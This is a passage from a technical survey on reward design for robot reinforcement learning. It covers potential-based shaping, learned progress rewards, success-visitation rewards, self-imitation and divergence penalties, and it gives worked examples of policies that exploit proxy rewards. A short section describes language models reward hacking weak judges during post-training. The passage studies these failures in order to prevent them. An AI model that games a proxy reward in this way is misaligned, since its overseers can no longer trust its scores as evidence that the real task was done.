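If the potential keeps its value when an attempt ends, each policy's return also includes $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$, which depends on where the attempt finished. In the pillar example, suppose the goal is 0.10 m from a pillar. The shaping term then gives 0.30 for retreating and −0.10 for reaching the goal. This difference hardly matters if reaching the goal also brings a bonus of 10, but with a bonus below 0.40, retreating would score higher.

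The error matters more when the potential and the success reward are of similar size. Suppose the potential is task progress from 0 to 1, success adds 1 point, and a collision ends the attempt. If the arm crashes at 90% progress, the final step should subtract the 0.9 points it gained. Without that subtraction, the arm keeps nearly as many points as the success reward provides.

Even a constant potential can change the best policy if it isn't set to zero when an attempt ends. With $\gamma$ = 0.99 and $\Phi$ = −8 everywhere, each ordinary step earns 0.99 × (−8) + 8 = 0.08 points. This looks like the capped clearance reward, under which finishing early lost points. But when the potential rises to zero at the end, the last step earns 8 points, which is the discounted value of earning 0.08 points per step forever, so finishing early loses nothing. An attempt stopped by a time limit needs the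 same final reward, which is easy to overlook because the arm's position doesn't show that the attempt has ended.

### What shaping does not fix

Potential-based shaping can prevent a dense term from creating a wrong optimum, but it can't correct faults in the underlying reward. If an engineer used Robometer's score as the success reward in the drawer task and added a potential, a policy that opened the wrong drawer could still outscore one that succeeded, by the same margin as before.

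The guarantee also does not ensure that training finds the best policy. Shaping shifts every policy's expected return by the same amount, so any local optimum in that return remains. For example, if standing still to avoid movement costs is a local optimum for an arm without shaping, it is still one with shaping. Shaping instead changes the information available to a learner while its estimates are still poor.

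Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* covers algorithms that estimate the value of each action. It shows that a learner that receives shaping rewards makes the same updates as one that receives no shaping but starts with the potential built into its estimates. The potential acts as an initial guess at those values. Task progress is probably a helpful guess, but clearance would initially bias the arm towards backing away, and training would have to correct that.

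Shaping also leaves the advantages used in policy gradients unchanged, because it lowers the value of every action in a state, and therefore the average value there, by the same $\Phi(s)$. If the learner knew these values exactly, shaping would make no difference. In practice, the learner has to estimate them from a limited number of rollouts, and a reward that arrives soon after a good action makes that easier.

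### Learned progress as a potential

The designer needs a potential for each task, and a learned progress model can provide one from camera images. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Robo-Dopamine*, trained a vision-language model on about 3,400 hours of robot, simulation and human video. The model compares two moments in an attempt and predicts the change in progress. It expresses a gain as a fraction of the remaining distance, so going from 60% to 70% counts as 0.25, and a loss as a fraction of the distance already covered, so falling from 60% to 30% counts as −0.5. This scaling keeps the reconstructed progress between 0 and 1. To limit drift, they average three estimates of progress: one built up step by step, one measured from the start and one measured from the goal.

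A simpler reward would pay the plain difference $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$. Tan and colleagues show that, with discounting and an endless attempt, this adds up to

$$(1-\gamma)\left[\Phi(s_1) + \gamma\,\Phi(s_2) + \gamma^2\,\Phi(s_3) + \dots\right] - \Phi(s_0)$$

The sum in brackets depends on the policy and favours reaching a high-progress state and staying there. They describe this as a reward for stagnation. Strictly, an arm that waits gets no further reward, but it keeps what it has, so it may do better by skipping a risky last step. Suppose an arm at 90% progress can try to finish, with an 80% chance of success and a 20% chance of falling permanently to 30%. The attempt changes its progress by 0.8 × 0.1 − 0.2 × 0.6 = −0.04 on average, so waiting scores higher.

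Tan and colleagues' actual reward adds the potential-based term to a success reward of 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, an arm that waits at 90% loses 0.009 points per step, while trying to finish is worth about 0.8 points from the success reward alone. On three physical tasks, the full method succeeded in 85.0% of trials, compared with 41.3% without the potential-based form. They report that without it, the arm learned to reach "good-enough" states and stop. This is consistent with the reward having the wrong optimum, although they don't give a competent policy's reward for comparison.

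They also compared the full method with reinforcement learning from a sparse reward. The second number in each cell is how many episodes it took to reach 80% of the final success rate.

| Reward | 10 simulated tasks | 8 physical tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 79.9%, 560 episodes | 68.0%, 183 episodes |
| Robo-Dopamine | 81.0%, 395 episodes | 95.2%, 150 episodes |

In simulation, learning was faster and the final success rate was almost the same, as the theory would suggest. On the physical robots, the sparse reward apparently left some policies stuck.

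The success reward is the weak point because, on the physical robots, an attempt counts as complete when the model's own progress estimate reaches 0.95. The same model therefore supplies both the potential and the reward that is supposed to tie it to the real task. The proof then applies to success as the model estimates it, whether or not the task is done. In a separate test on 180 recorded rollouts, the model distinguished complete, partial and failed attempts with 92.8% accuracy, making 13 errors even before a policy had a chance to exploit them. The proof also assumes that attempts never end, so it does not cover a real attempt that stops at 90% progress without a final deduction from the reward.

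Tan and colleagues offer an optional safeguard against false progress in unfamiliar states. It compares progress estimated from the start with progress estimated from the goal, and largely ignores an update when the two disagree. This check would not catch an error that affects both estimates equally.

In *Rewarding DINO*, Krack, Jülg and colleagues (2026) tie training to a better measure, the simulator's own success signal. Their potential comes from a small network on top of frozen image and language models. The network takes two camera views and a written goal and outputs one score. They trained it on pairs of moments from 24 simulated tasks to give the higher score to the moment with the higher hand-written reward. It ordered more than 80% of pairs correctly when their rewards differed by 6% to 70% of the full range.

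They then trained policies from scratch with PPO on eight of these tasks, for up to a million steps each. Most of the tasks could be solved only with the hand-written dense reward or the learned potential, but the success signal alone was enough for some, such as closing a window. PPO did not solve the assembly task with any of the rewards, even though a policy that performs the assembly has the highest return under the shaped reward.

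The network's accuracy on pairs fell from 93% to 51% on closing a drawer, a task left out of its training. Part of the drop comes from the hand-written reward for that task, which is nearly all-or-nothing and so gives few meaningful differences to predict. Used to shape the true success reward, a potential this bad could slow training or mislead it for a while, but it could not make leaving the drawer open the better policy.

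Krack and colleagues caution that the guarantee does not strictly apply to their method, because cameras may miss part of the state. However, even with an incomplete view, the telescoping sum cancels for any sequence of scores, as long as the first score does not depend on the policy and the last is zero. In practice, though, a learner may not be able to predict rewards that depend on things it can't observe.

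### Success visitation matching

A potential requires someone to specify or train a measure of progress beforehand. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, by Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (June 2026), instead derives a dense reward from the robot's own successes and failures. It needs only a success signal, and works as follows:

1. Run the starting policy for some episodes, 20 in most of the experiments, and sort them into successes and failures.
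2. Train a discriminator, a classifier that takes a state and an action and estimates the probability $\hat f(s,a)$ that they came from a successful episode. Training draws equally from both groups, so common failures do not swamp rare successes.
3. Reward the policy for success and for state-action pairs that are more typical of successes than of failures.
4. Run the updated policy, add each new episode to the appropriate group, retrain the discriminator, and repeat.

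The reward in the third step is

$$r(s,a) = r^{\text{out}}(s) + \lambda\,\text{clip}_\beta\!\left(\log\frac{\hat f(s,a)}{1-\hat f(s,a)}\right)$$

where $r^{\text{out}}$ is 1 on success and 0 otherwise, and the clip keeps the logarithm between $-\beta$ and $\beta$. With a well-trained discriminator, the fraction equals the frequency of the pair in successful episodes divided by its frequency in failed ones. If a certain approach to a drawer handle is three times as common in successes, the logarithm is about 1.1. With $\lambda$ = 0.05, the value used in most of the simulations, that step earns about 0.055 points. An approach three times as common in failures loses the same amount.

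Without the clip, the policy's average total reward is

$$J(\pi) + \lambda\sum_h\left[\mathrm{KL}(w_h^\pi \,\|\, w_h^-) - \mathrm{KL}(w_h^\pi \,\|\, w_h^+)\right]$$

$J(\pi)$ is the success rate, $w_h^\pi$ describes how often the policy visits each state-action pair at step $h$, and $w_h^+$ and $w_h^-$ describe how often past successes and failures visited them. The policy improves when its visits resemble those of the successes and differ from those of the failures.

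If the success signal is accurate, this should help with mistakes like opening the wrong drawer. Those attempts would go into the failure group, and movements towards the wrong drawer would start to lose reward. If the signal is unreliable, the same attempts would go into the success group, and the dense reward would reinforce the mistake at every step.

### Why the best policy still succeeds

This reward is not potential-based, so a proof that it leaves the best policy unchanged needs assumptions about the environment. Tsao and colleagues assume that attempts have a fixed length and that the same action in the same state always has the same result, although the starting state may vary. They also assume that after a success, the robot enters and stays in a final state that it can reach only by succeeding. Their proof replaces the trained discriminator with exact counts of past visits, kept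 separately for each step of an attempt. Any pair that does not appear in a past success at the same step gets the lowest possible dense reward, $-\lambda\beta$.

A state is a dead end at a given step if the robot has not yet succeeded and no longer has time to. No successful attempt can pass through that state at that step, so the robot gets $-\lambda\beta$ there and at every later step, whatever it does.

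When success is still possible but not yet achieved, at least one action keeps it possible. If the robot takes that action and goes on to succeed, it earns at least $-\lambda\beta$ on each remaining step, plus 1 for the success. If it takes an action that leads to a dead end, it earns exactly $-\lambda\beta$ on each step from the current one onward, because no past success can contain that action at that step. The successful route therefore earns at least 1 point more.

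Applying this argument backwards from the last step shows that the best policy avoids dead ends whenever it can, so it succeeds from every starting state where success is possible. This holds for any positive $\lambda$ and $\beta$ and any collection of past episodes. However, if the collection contains no successes, the dense reward is the same everywhere and cannot guide learning.

The assumption of consistent results may fail on a real robot, where the same grasp may hold once and slip the next time. A risky grasp that has worked even once then appears among the successes, so it no longer gets the lowest reward. At $\lambda$ = 0.05, twenty steps with a logarithm of 1 each add 1 point in total, as much as success does. A route with many such steps could therefore score higher than a slightly more reliable one.

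The implementation also differs from the proof in using one discriminator for all steps. The discriminator may give a gripper hovering beside a handle as much reward near the end of an attempt, when it is too late to open the drawer, as near the start. A policy could collect reward by hovering, but its attempts would fail and join the failure group, and retraining the discriminator would lower the reward for hovering. When Tsao and colleagues gave the discriminator the step number, performance did not improve on average.

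### Results of success visitation matching

The main simulated tests covered 16 kitchen tasks from LIBERO, a manipulation benchmark. The starting policy, trained by imitation, succeeded in 1% to 55% of attempts, depending on the task. Tsao and colleagues improved it either by training the choice of starting noise for a frozen diffusion policy or by training a small correction to the policy's actions. With the new reward, average success rose above 80% under both methods. Compared with the alternatives, training the correction with the new reward either took at most half as many steps or reached a significantly higher success rate.

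In a different simulator, on three tasks of moving an object from a counter to a cabinet, success reached about 90% with this reward, while none of the other rewards produced any improvement. Fine-tuning π0 with this reward on four tasks raised its success from between 10% and 30% to 90%, in about half as many steps as with the success reward alone. The simulated results are averages over three training runs.

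In the physical tests, a WidowX arm had to put corn in a pot, open a drawer and cover a knife with a cloth, and a person supplied the success signal. The policy trained with the method exceeded 80% success on all three tasks, while the policy trained on the success signal alone failed to learn the first two. Each measurement comes from only 20 attempts, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but chance is less likely to explain why one policy learned those two tasks and the other did not. The tests also suggest that the method can work when the proof's assumption of consistent results does not hold.

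Failed episodes were useful for training, as well as successful ones. In one experiment, Tsao and colleagues mixed successful episodes into the failure group, which weakened the penalty for behaviour typical of failures. The more they mixed in, the more slowly the policy learned. Replacing the dense reward with a term that trained the policy to copy successful actions directly also worked less well.

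Tsao and colleagues also tested training that began with 200 demonstrations and an untrained policy. The new reward again did much better than the success reward alone, but only about as well as GAIL, an older method that rewards resemblance to demonstrations and does not use the success signal. They suggest that the two methods' discriminators are trained on nearly the same data here, because an untrained policy produces only failures. Sorting new attempts by outcome probably starts to help once the policy succeeds some of the time.

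### Progress along a single demonstration

*RARM* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures progress by locating the robot's current behaviour within one successful demonstration. It first trains a network to compare five-frame clips, using videos of ordinary scenes with people, animals and vehicles, and no robot data. The network learns to give two clips a high score if they come from the same part of a video, and a low score if they come from different parts or different videos, or if one is reversed. The reversed clips teach it to account for the direction of movement.

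For a new task, RARM divides the demonstration into overlapping clips and assigns each a progress value between 0 and 1 according to its position. During training, it searches all of these clips for the best match to the robot's latest clip, so it can still track progress when the arm pauses or moves faster or slower than the demonstrator. The robot receives 1 point if the match passes a confidence test and its progress value is higher than any the robot has already reached in that attempt, and nothing otherwise.

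The confidence test uses a different threshold for each clip, because some movements score highly against almost anything. To set the threshold, RARM compares the demonstration with itself to find the highest score each clip can get, then subtracts a fixed margin of 0.5. Matches that score below the threshold do not count.

Because the robot is rewarded only once for each level of progress, it can't earn points by moving back and forth. Unlike a potential-based reward, however, this reward never subtracts points for lost progress, so a robot that follows 36 of 40 stages and then drops the object could keep 36 points. Each advance also earns the same amount however far it goes, so a robot that takes a shortcut may earn less than one that passes through every stage of the demonstration. There is no proof that the policy that earns the most reward under RARM completes the task, and RARM's protection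 against reward hacking depends on how reliably the confidence test rejects false progress.

Yang and colleagues illustrate that test with one successful and one failed attempt at folding cloth. For every model, they awarded 1 point for each new maximum in estimated progress, then divided the failed attempt's total by the successful one's. The ratio was 0.50 for RARM, compared with 0.84 for Robo-Dopamine's model, 0.88 for Robometer and 0.97 for GVL, all three of which use vision-language models. Without its confidence test, RARM gave the failed attempt about 1.89 times as many points as the successful one.

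A single pair of rollouts can show that the test matters in this case, but not how often each model over-rewards failure. The common rule also differs from how some of these models normally produce rewards. For example, Robo-Dopamine's potential-based reward would subtract reward when the robot lost progress it had made. Zero isn't necessarily the ideal ratio either, since a failed attempt may complete part of the fold.

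The robot trials are stronger evidence. Yang and colleagues used each reward to improve π0 on a two-armed robot by training how its starting noise is chosen. The table shows the number of successes in 30 trials before training and after 90 training episodes.

| Task | Before | Success reward only | Robometer | RARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 10 | 23 | 20 | 29 |
| Take an eraser from a box | 5 | 20 | 20 | 25 |
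| Pass a container between arms | 2 | 14 | 5 | 23 |
| Fold a shirt | 2 | 7 | 9 | 25 |

The difference is largest for the shirt, which requires two folds and a rotation in the right order. The starting policy almost never completed all three stages, so the success reward gave little guidance, whereas RARM could reward a partial fold. After 30 episodes, RARM and Robometer had each succeeded in only 4 of 30 trials, so RARM's advantage appeared later in training. On the container task, Robometer did worse than the success reward alone, which suggests that a misleading dense reward can be worse than a sparse one. The trials compare individual trained policies, so they don't show how much the results would vary between training runs.

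In simulation, RARM had the best overall results across nine tasks, with five training runs each. But the policies trained with RARM also received 5 points for true task success and lost 0.5 points per step. Policies trained with the other reward models received the success reward too, so the comparison is still informative. It does not show that RARM's progress reward would lead to success by itself, because the success reward may have corrected some of its errors.

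Yang and colleagues also tested what happens when the robot leaves the demonstrated path. On long simulated tasks, the policy trained with RARM succeeded in 95.6% of undisturbed attempts and 48.2% of those in which the researchers displaced the arm by 20 cm partway through. The policy trained with Robometer succeeded in 48.8% and 23.7%. The RARM policy could often recover, even though the demonstration did not include a recovery.

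RARM does not need a demonstration with exactly the same object. In one simulated task, training worked about as well when the demonstration showed an object of a different shape and colour, or was a video generated from a picture and a written instruction. This saves work, but when the choice of object matters, a network that accepts a different mug as equivalent might also accept the right movement on the wrong mug. The robot trials report only successes, so they don't show whether such mistakes became more common. Yang and colleagues also expect difficulty with repetitive tasks, where the same view can occur at several stages.

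## Imitating successful behaviour during reinforcement learning

RARM uses a demonstration to compute a reward. Successful behaviour can also shape a policy more directly, through a training term that makes the policy's actions more like recorded ones. This term does not depend on the proxy reward, so it may keep the policy on the task when the proxy rewards other behaviour. Its effect depends on how long it stays in the objective and who judged the recorded behaviour successful.

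### Four ways to add imitation

Most methods that mix reinforcement learning with imitation minimise some version of this loss:

$$L(\theta) = -J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi_\theta) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(o,a)\sim D}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(a \mid o)\big] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The first term is the usual return with its sign reversed. The second is a behaviour-cloning loss on a set $D$ of recorded observations and actions, and the third penalises the policy for departing from a fixed reference policy. Four common methods use these terms differently:

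- A warm start clones demonstrations first and then sets $\lambda$ and $\beta$ to zero. It changes where reinforcement learning begins but leaves its objective alone.
- A persistent cloning loss keeps $\lambda$ above zero, with demonstrations in $D$.
- A reference-policy penalty keeps $\beta$ above zero. It needs no recordings, because it compares the two policies on whatever the trained policy does.
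- Self-imitation also keeps $\lambda$ above zero, but fills $D$ with the policy's own best attempts, so $D$ changes during training.

A warm start can help a policy get past a local optimum, but it doesn't change which policy scores highest under the objective, even when that policy is the wrong one. The other three methods change the objective itself, so with enough weight they can change which policy scores highest.

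The pillar task shows how much weight that takes. With the uncapped clearance reward, retreating scored 50 and doing the task scored 13. Suppose the policy retreats in a share $q$ of its attempts, the demonstrations always go to the goal, and the cloning loss counts each demonstration's choice once. Training then maximises

$$13 + 37q + \lambda \log(1-q)$$

which is highest at $q = 1 - \lambda/37$, or at zero if $\lambda$ is 37 or more. A weight of 37 therefore eliminates retreats, while a weight of 10 leaves 73% of them.

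Many methods reduce $\lambda$ during training so that the policy can improve on its demonstrator, and some similarly reduce guidance from a frozen VLA model. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the optimal share of retreats in the pillar task approaches 100%, because only the proxy is left in the objective. The policy may not start retreating, since a policy gradient learns only from behaviour that the policy tries, and by then it may never try a retreat. But the competent policy is then at a local optimum of the proxy, and more exploration or a better optimiser could lead it to retreat.

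### A stacking arm that stopped early

Imitation did fix a failure in an early experiment with a persistent cloning loss. In *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations*, Nair, McGrew and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated Fetch arm to stack blocks, using 100 demonstrations a person recorded in virtual reality. With two or three blocks, the arm earned reward only when every block was in place. With four or more, its reward at each step was the number of blocks in place minus one. The table gives median success rates.

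| Task | Reinforcement learning with cloning loss | Cloning only | Warm start, then reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning without demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 blocks | 99% | 65% | 65% | 0% |
| 3 blocks | 99% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| 4 blocks | 91% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The medians come from five training runs for three blocks and only two runs for four blocks, but the differences are too large for the small number of runs to matter much.

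The warm start gave no improvement over plain cloning. Nair and colleagues explain that their algorithm updates the policy using a critic, a network that estimates the value of each action. The demonstrations had trained the policy but not the critic, whose poor estimates destroyed the policy's skill in the first epoch. This is a weakness of that algorithm rather than of warm starts in general. Dong and colleagues' policies, for example, improved from 40% success after a warm start to near-perfect success.

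With four blocks, Nair and colleagues also removed the cloning loss but left the demonstrations in the data that trained the critic. The arm then learned to add one block to the tower and stop, and it never completed the task. Adding a block raises the reward by 1 for each remaining step, and knocking one off lowers it by at least 1, so trying for another block increases the total reward only if the arm adds blocks more often than it dislodges them. The arm trained with the cloning loss finished the tower 91% of the time and so collected more of the same reward. Stopping after one block was therefore a local optimum, as Nair and colleagues also describe it.

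To let the arm surpass imperfect demonstrations, they apply the cloning loss only where the critic rates the demonstrator's action above the policy's own. This filter sped up learning with three blocks and gave mixed results on taller towers. It would make the method a poor defence against a wrong optimum, because the critic learns from the training reward. In the pillar task with uncapped clearance, the critic would come to rate backing away higher than approaching the goal, and the filter would switch off imitation where the arm needed it.

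*Reinforcement and Imitation Learning for Diverse Visuomotor Skills* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2018) put imitation into the reward instead. Half of the reward came from GAIL, which rewards resemblance to demonstrations, and half came from stages of the task, such as reaching, lifting and stacking. With 30 demonstrations per task, a simulated Jaco arm learned all six tasks using the combined reward, but not using either half alone. On block stacking, arms trained on only one half learned to lift but not to stack. Lifting was another local optimum, with average returns of 200 to 300, compared with more than 400 for arms that stacked.

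### Copying the policy's own successes

Demonstrations take a lot of work to collect, and a fixed set of them stops being useful once the policy is better than the demonstrator. Self-imitation avoids both problems. In its simplest form, filtered cloning, the robot makes many attempts, a check discards the failures, and the policy learns to imitate the rest.

Suppose an arm has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet and can use a narrow or a wide grip. The narrow grip works 90% of the time and the wide grip 30%, and the policy starts by using each equally often. It succeeds in 60 of 100 attempts, 45 with the narrow grip and 15 with the wide one. A policy cloned from these successes uses the narrow grip 75% of the time and succeeds in 75% of attempts. After another round of collecting successes and cloning them, it uses the narrow grip 90% of the time and succeeds in 84% of attempts. Each round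 multiplies each behaviour's share by its success rate, then rescales the shares to total 100%, so the success rate can't fall except through errors in sampling or fitting.

If the proxy reward selects the attempts instead, self-imitation reinforces whatever behaviour the proxy favours, even if that behaviour fails the task. Suppose 10% of attempts in the pillar task are retreats, and the buffer keeps the top-scoring 10% under the uncapped reward. Every attempt in the buffer is then a retreat, and one round of cloning produces an arm that always backs away.

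Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *VLA Model Post-Training via Action-Chunked PPO and Self Behavior Cloning*, use a rule based on success. They start the buffer with ten demonstrations per task. An attempt by the policy enters only if it succeeds and takes no longer than the longest of those demonstrations. Training minimises

$$\tanh\!\left(\frac{t}{40{,}000}\right) L_{\text{PPO}} + L_{\text{BC}}$$

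where $t$ is the training step and $L_{\text{BC}}$ is the cloning loss on the buffer. At first only imitation counts, because the critic is still unreliable. The PPO weight reaches 0.76 after 40,000 steps and levels off at 1. The cloning weight stays at 1 throughout, so imitation never disappears from the objective.

On ten simulated tasks from the MetaWorld benchmark, this method succeeded in 93% of attempts on average, compared with 24% for plain PPO, 70% for cloning the ten demonstrations, and 89% for cloning 100 demonstrations. Part of the gain comes from grouping actions into chunks of four. On the pushing task, Wang and colleagues measured 77% for the full method and about 40% without chunks, while plain PPO never succeeded. When the buffer never changed, training improved only marginally on cloning. Adding the policy's attempts to the buffer without restriction lowered performance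 by roughly 10%.

The length limit could admit poor behaviour in other tasks. In the pillar task, the shortest successful paths graze the pillar, so a rule based on success and speed would admit them unless the success check also required some clearance.

*Match or Replay* (Chaudhary, Behera and Mondal, 2026) instead selects attempts to imitate by their training reward. When rewards are dense, the method keeps the highest-scoring attempt so far and trains more often on steps whose states resemble it. When rewards are sparse, it keeps the ten highest-scoring attempts and replays them. The dense-reward version learned faster than plain PPO in simulated locomotion, and the sparse-reward version learned faster in mazes. Imitating in 10% to 30% of updates generally worked best, and imitating more often led to worse policies on all but the simplest tasks.

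In those tests the training reward was also the measure of performance, so selecting attempts by reward did no harm. The highest-scoring attempts under a sparse reward are the successes, but under a flawed dense reward the highest-scoring attempt so far might be a hack. With the uncapped clearance reward, the first retreat would replace every successful attempt the arm had made.

### A chess king moved by a cheap arm

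Even an accurate success check doesn't guarantee that self-imitation will help. In *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data*, Kripner and Straka (2026) trained the VLA model π0.5 to move a chess king between two named squares with a low-cost arm. A simulated attempt succeeds if the king ends up standing with its centre inside the correct square and the arm returns to rest. The check uses the simulator's state, so a policy can't pass by only appearing to succeed.

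They first trained a policy to imitate 1,000 simulated demonstrations, and it succeeded 32% of the time. They then recorded 1,000 of its attempts and trained new policies on the demonstrations plus these attempts. Some of the new policies used RECAP, the method behind *π*0.6*. RECAP trains on both successes and failures, labels each moment as better or worse than expected, and then gives the policy the "better" label when it runs. The table gives success rates over 1,000 test attempts, with every policy trained for the same number of updates.

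| Training data | Success |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 29.9% |
| Plus successful attempts (filtered cloning) | 32.9% |
| Plus all attempts, labelled by a value network (RECAP) | 30.0% |
| Plus all attempts, labelled by final outcome | 29.8% |
| Plus attempts corrected by an automatic coach, with RECAP labels | 34.7% |
| Plus successful coached attempts (filtered cloning) | 28.9% |

Each figure has a margin of about three points either way, so filtered cloning shows no clear gain. With about twice as many updates, filtered cloning reached 34%, compared with 32% for demonstrations only. The coached RECAP policy did better than plain cloning here but worse on an easier set of moves (46% against 50%). Reinforcement learning didn't measurably improve success either, in any of four runs where Kripner and Straka used PPO to train a small network to adjust the frozen policy's joint angles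 by up to 3°.

The experiment was probably too small to detect a benefit from filtered cloning. At a 32% success rate, only about 320 attempts passed the check. Increasing the number of demonstrations from 1,000 to about 3,200 raised success by 8 points in the same study. If gains grow with the logarithm of dataset size, 320 extra expert demonstrations would have added about 2 points, less than the margin of error. The policy's own successes may help even less, since they mostly show moves it can already make. The study also covered only one task, with one training run per setting.

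### Who decides what counts as success

The methods above use quite different rules for choosing what to imitate:

| Method | Behaviour it imitates | What decides |
|---|---|---|
| Nair and colleagues | Human demonstrations | People, then a filter that depends on the training reward |
| Zhu and colleagues | Human demonstrations | The people who recorded them |
| Wang and colleagues | Scripted demonstrations and the policy's own attempts | The benchmark's success signal and a length limit |
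| Kripner and Straka | Scripted demonstrations and the policy's own attempts | The simulator's state |
| Chaudhary and colleagues | The policy's own attempts | The training reward |

The stacking experiment relied heavily on human judgement. Nair and colleagues rejected more than half of the recorded six-block demonstrations because the operator had knocked the tower over when letting go of a block. But when the task was to slide a puck to a target, only 7 of the 100 demonstrations they used succeeded, so a demonstration doesn't necessarily show successful behaviour.

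On a physical robot, a vision model may have to decide which attempts succeeded. The yes-or-no judge that Gumbsch and colleagues tested often reported success when the arm had only picked up the nut, so imitating the attempts it accepted would teach the arm to stop at that point. Robometer's success test would do little better on the drawer task. In 1,000 attempts, Luo and colleagues' starting policy opens the right drawer about 172 times and makes a wrong-object failure about 141 times. On a different set of drawer attempts, they found that the test passed 73% of successes and 89% of wrong-drawer attempts. At those rates, the buffer would contain about 126 successes and 125 wrong-drawer attempts, and cloning it would teach both behaviours about equally.

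### Penalties for leaving a reference policy

A reference-policy penalty avoids the problem of selecting attempts, because it compares the trained policy with the reference on everything it does. But the reference's bad habits then become part of the standard. The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies the probability of each rollout by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales, as the drawer experiments showed. If retreats score 50 and the task scores 13, the share of retreats rises from $p$ to

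$$\frac{p\,e^{37/\beta}}{p\,e^{37/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

| Retreats by the reference policy | β = 100 | β = 37 | β = 10 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | 23% | 82% | 99.5% |
| 0.1% | 0.14% | 0.27% | 3.9% | 62% |

A stronger penalty makes retreats increase more slowly, but no penalty brings them below their starting rate. The cloning loss in the earlier example could eliminate retreats because its demonstrations contained none. A reference policy that never retreated would also eliminate them here, because the KL divergence is infinite for any policy that does something the reference never does.

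Strong penalties also limit improvement when the reward is sound. Under the capped clearance reward, retreating scores 8 and completing the task scores 11.2, so training should reduce retreats. Starting from 10%, they fall to 0.5% at β = 1 but only to 9% at β = 37. The best penalty strength therefore depends on whether the proxy ranks the two behaviours correctly, which the designer may not know.

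Luo and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Wrong-drawer failures increased with KL distance from the starting policy at every checkpoint they measured, so stopping earlier would have reduced these failures but not reversed the trend. In the run that trained only the choice of noise, wrong-drawer failures came to dominate despite a weak KL penalty towards the initial choices.

Language models show similar limits. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes training a model on a weaker judge's scores with penalty weights from 0 to 0.1. Reward hacking, as measured by a stronger judge, was similar at every weight. In *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), training without any penalty reduced the share of hacks in one setting. Adding a strong penalty there removed this reduction and lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%, because it kept the model at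 its original mix of hacks and real solutions.

### Penalising unfamiliar states

Most reference penalties compare the probabilities of actions. A small change in each action can still take the robot somewhere the reference never goes. An arm that drifts 2 mm farther from the pillar at every step behaves almost normally at any one moment, but after 100 steps it is 20 cm away. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalise differences in how often the two policies visit each combination of state and action. They measure these differences with the chi-squared divergence,

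$$\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\text{base}}) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\left[\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_{\text{base}}(s,a)} - 1\right]$$

where $\mu_\pi$ and $\mu_{\text{base}}$ are the shares of discounted time that the trained and base policies spend on each pair. If the proxy has correlation $r > 0$ with the true reward under the base policy, and the trained policy visits only pairs that the base policy sometimes visits, then

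$$G \;\ge\; \frac{g - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}}{r}$$

Here $G$ is the trained policy's gain in true return over the base policy, in standard deviations of the true reward, and $g$ is its gain in proxy return, in standard deviations of the proxy. The square root is a penalty for unfamiliar behaviour, and $\chi^2$ is the divergence defined above. If the correlation is 0.8 and the proxy return has risen by one standard deviation, the bound guarantees a true improvement as long as the divergence is below 1/0.36, or about 2.8. With a correlation of 0.5, the limit falls to about 1.3. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that almost no penalty on action probabilities alone can provide such a guarantee in general.

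The chi-squared divergence grows much faster than KL as the behaviour a policy adopts gets rarer under the base policy. If we treat each attempt at the pillar task as a single decision, a policy that always retreats has a chi-squared divergence of $1/p - 1$ and a KL divergence of $\log(1/p)$, where $p$ is the fraction of attempts in which the base policy retreats. These are 9 and 2.3 when $p$ is 10%, and 999 and 6.9 when $p$ is 0.1%.

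The bound is consistent with the growth of retreats in the pillar example, because it requires a positive correlation between the score and the true reward across attempts. If every attempt by the base policy either retreats or reaches the goal, the failures are exactly the attempts with the higher clearance score, so the correlation is −1. The drawer task meets the requirement, because Robometer usually scored successes well above the average attempt, and success did rise there. However, the bound covers only the true reward as defined, so it gives no protection against opening the wrong drawer if that reward measures only success.

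To apply the idea, Laidlaw and colleagues train a classifier to tell the trained policy's states and actions from the base policy's, and convert its output into a penalty. They tested this in five environments, none with a robot arm. One was a language model, for which the two kinds of penalty are equivalent. The table gives the median true return in the other four, including a small grid world where a robot gets proxy reward for watering tomatoes and also for standing in a sprinkler.

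| Environment | Base policy | Proxy with KL penalty on actions | Proxy with chi-squared penalty on visits | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2,280 | −1,330 | −1,150 | −930 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.3 | −12.2 | −11.2 | −2.7 |
| Insulin dosing | −72,600 | −73,400 | −47,600 | −43,400 |
| Tomato watering | 5.9 | 6.3 | 9.2 | 8.5 |

All of the penalised policies did far better than those trained on the proxy without a penalty. For insulin and pandemic policy, however, the penalty on visits improved on the base policy, but the penalty on actions gave no real improvement. These results are somewhat optimistic because they use the penalty strength that gave the highest true return, which a designer who needs a proxy could not measure.

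In their 2026 follow-up on robust optimisation, Liu and colleagues found that this method's classifier received so few updates that it often failed to recognise unfamiliar behaviour. The policies still visited states and actions that the base policy never did, but training the classifier for longer greatly reduced such visits.

Liu and colleagues also changed the objective. Their method considers every possible true reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy, finds the one under which the current policy does worst, and improves the policy on that. In the same notation, the resulting lower bound on $G$ is

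$$r\,g - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\text{base}}) - g^2}$$

This bound is never lower than the original. But both are positive under the same condition, $g > \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}$, so they rule out reward hacking for exactly the same policies. The new bound helps by changing which policy training selects. In the experiments, the new method had better worst-case returns than the original, and its true returns were competitive.

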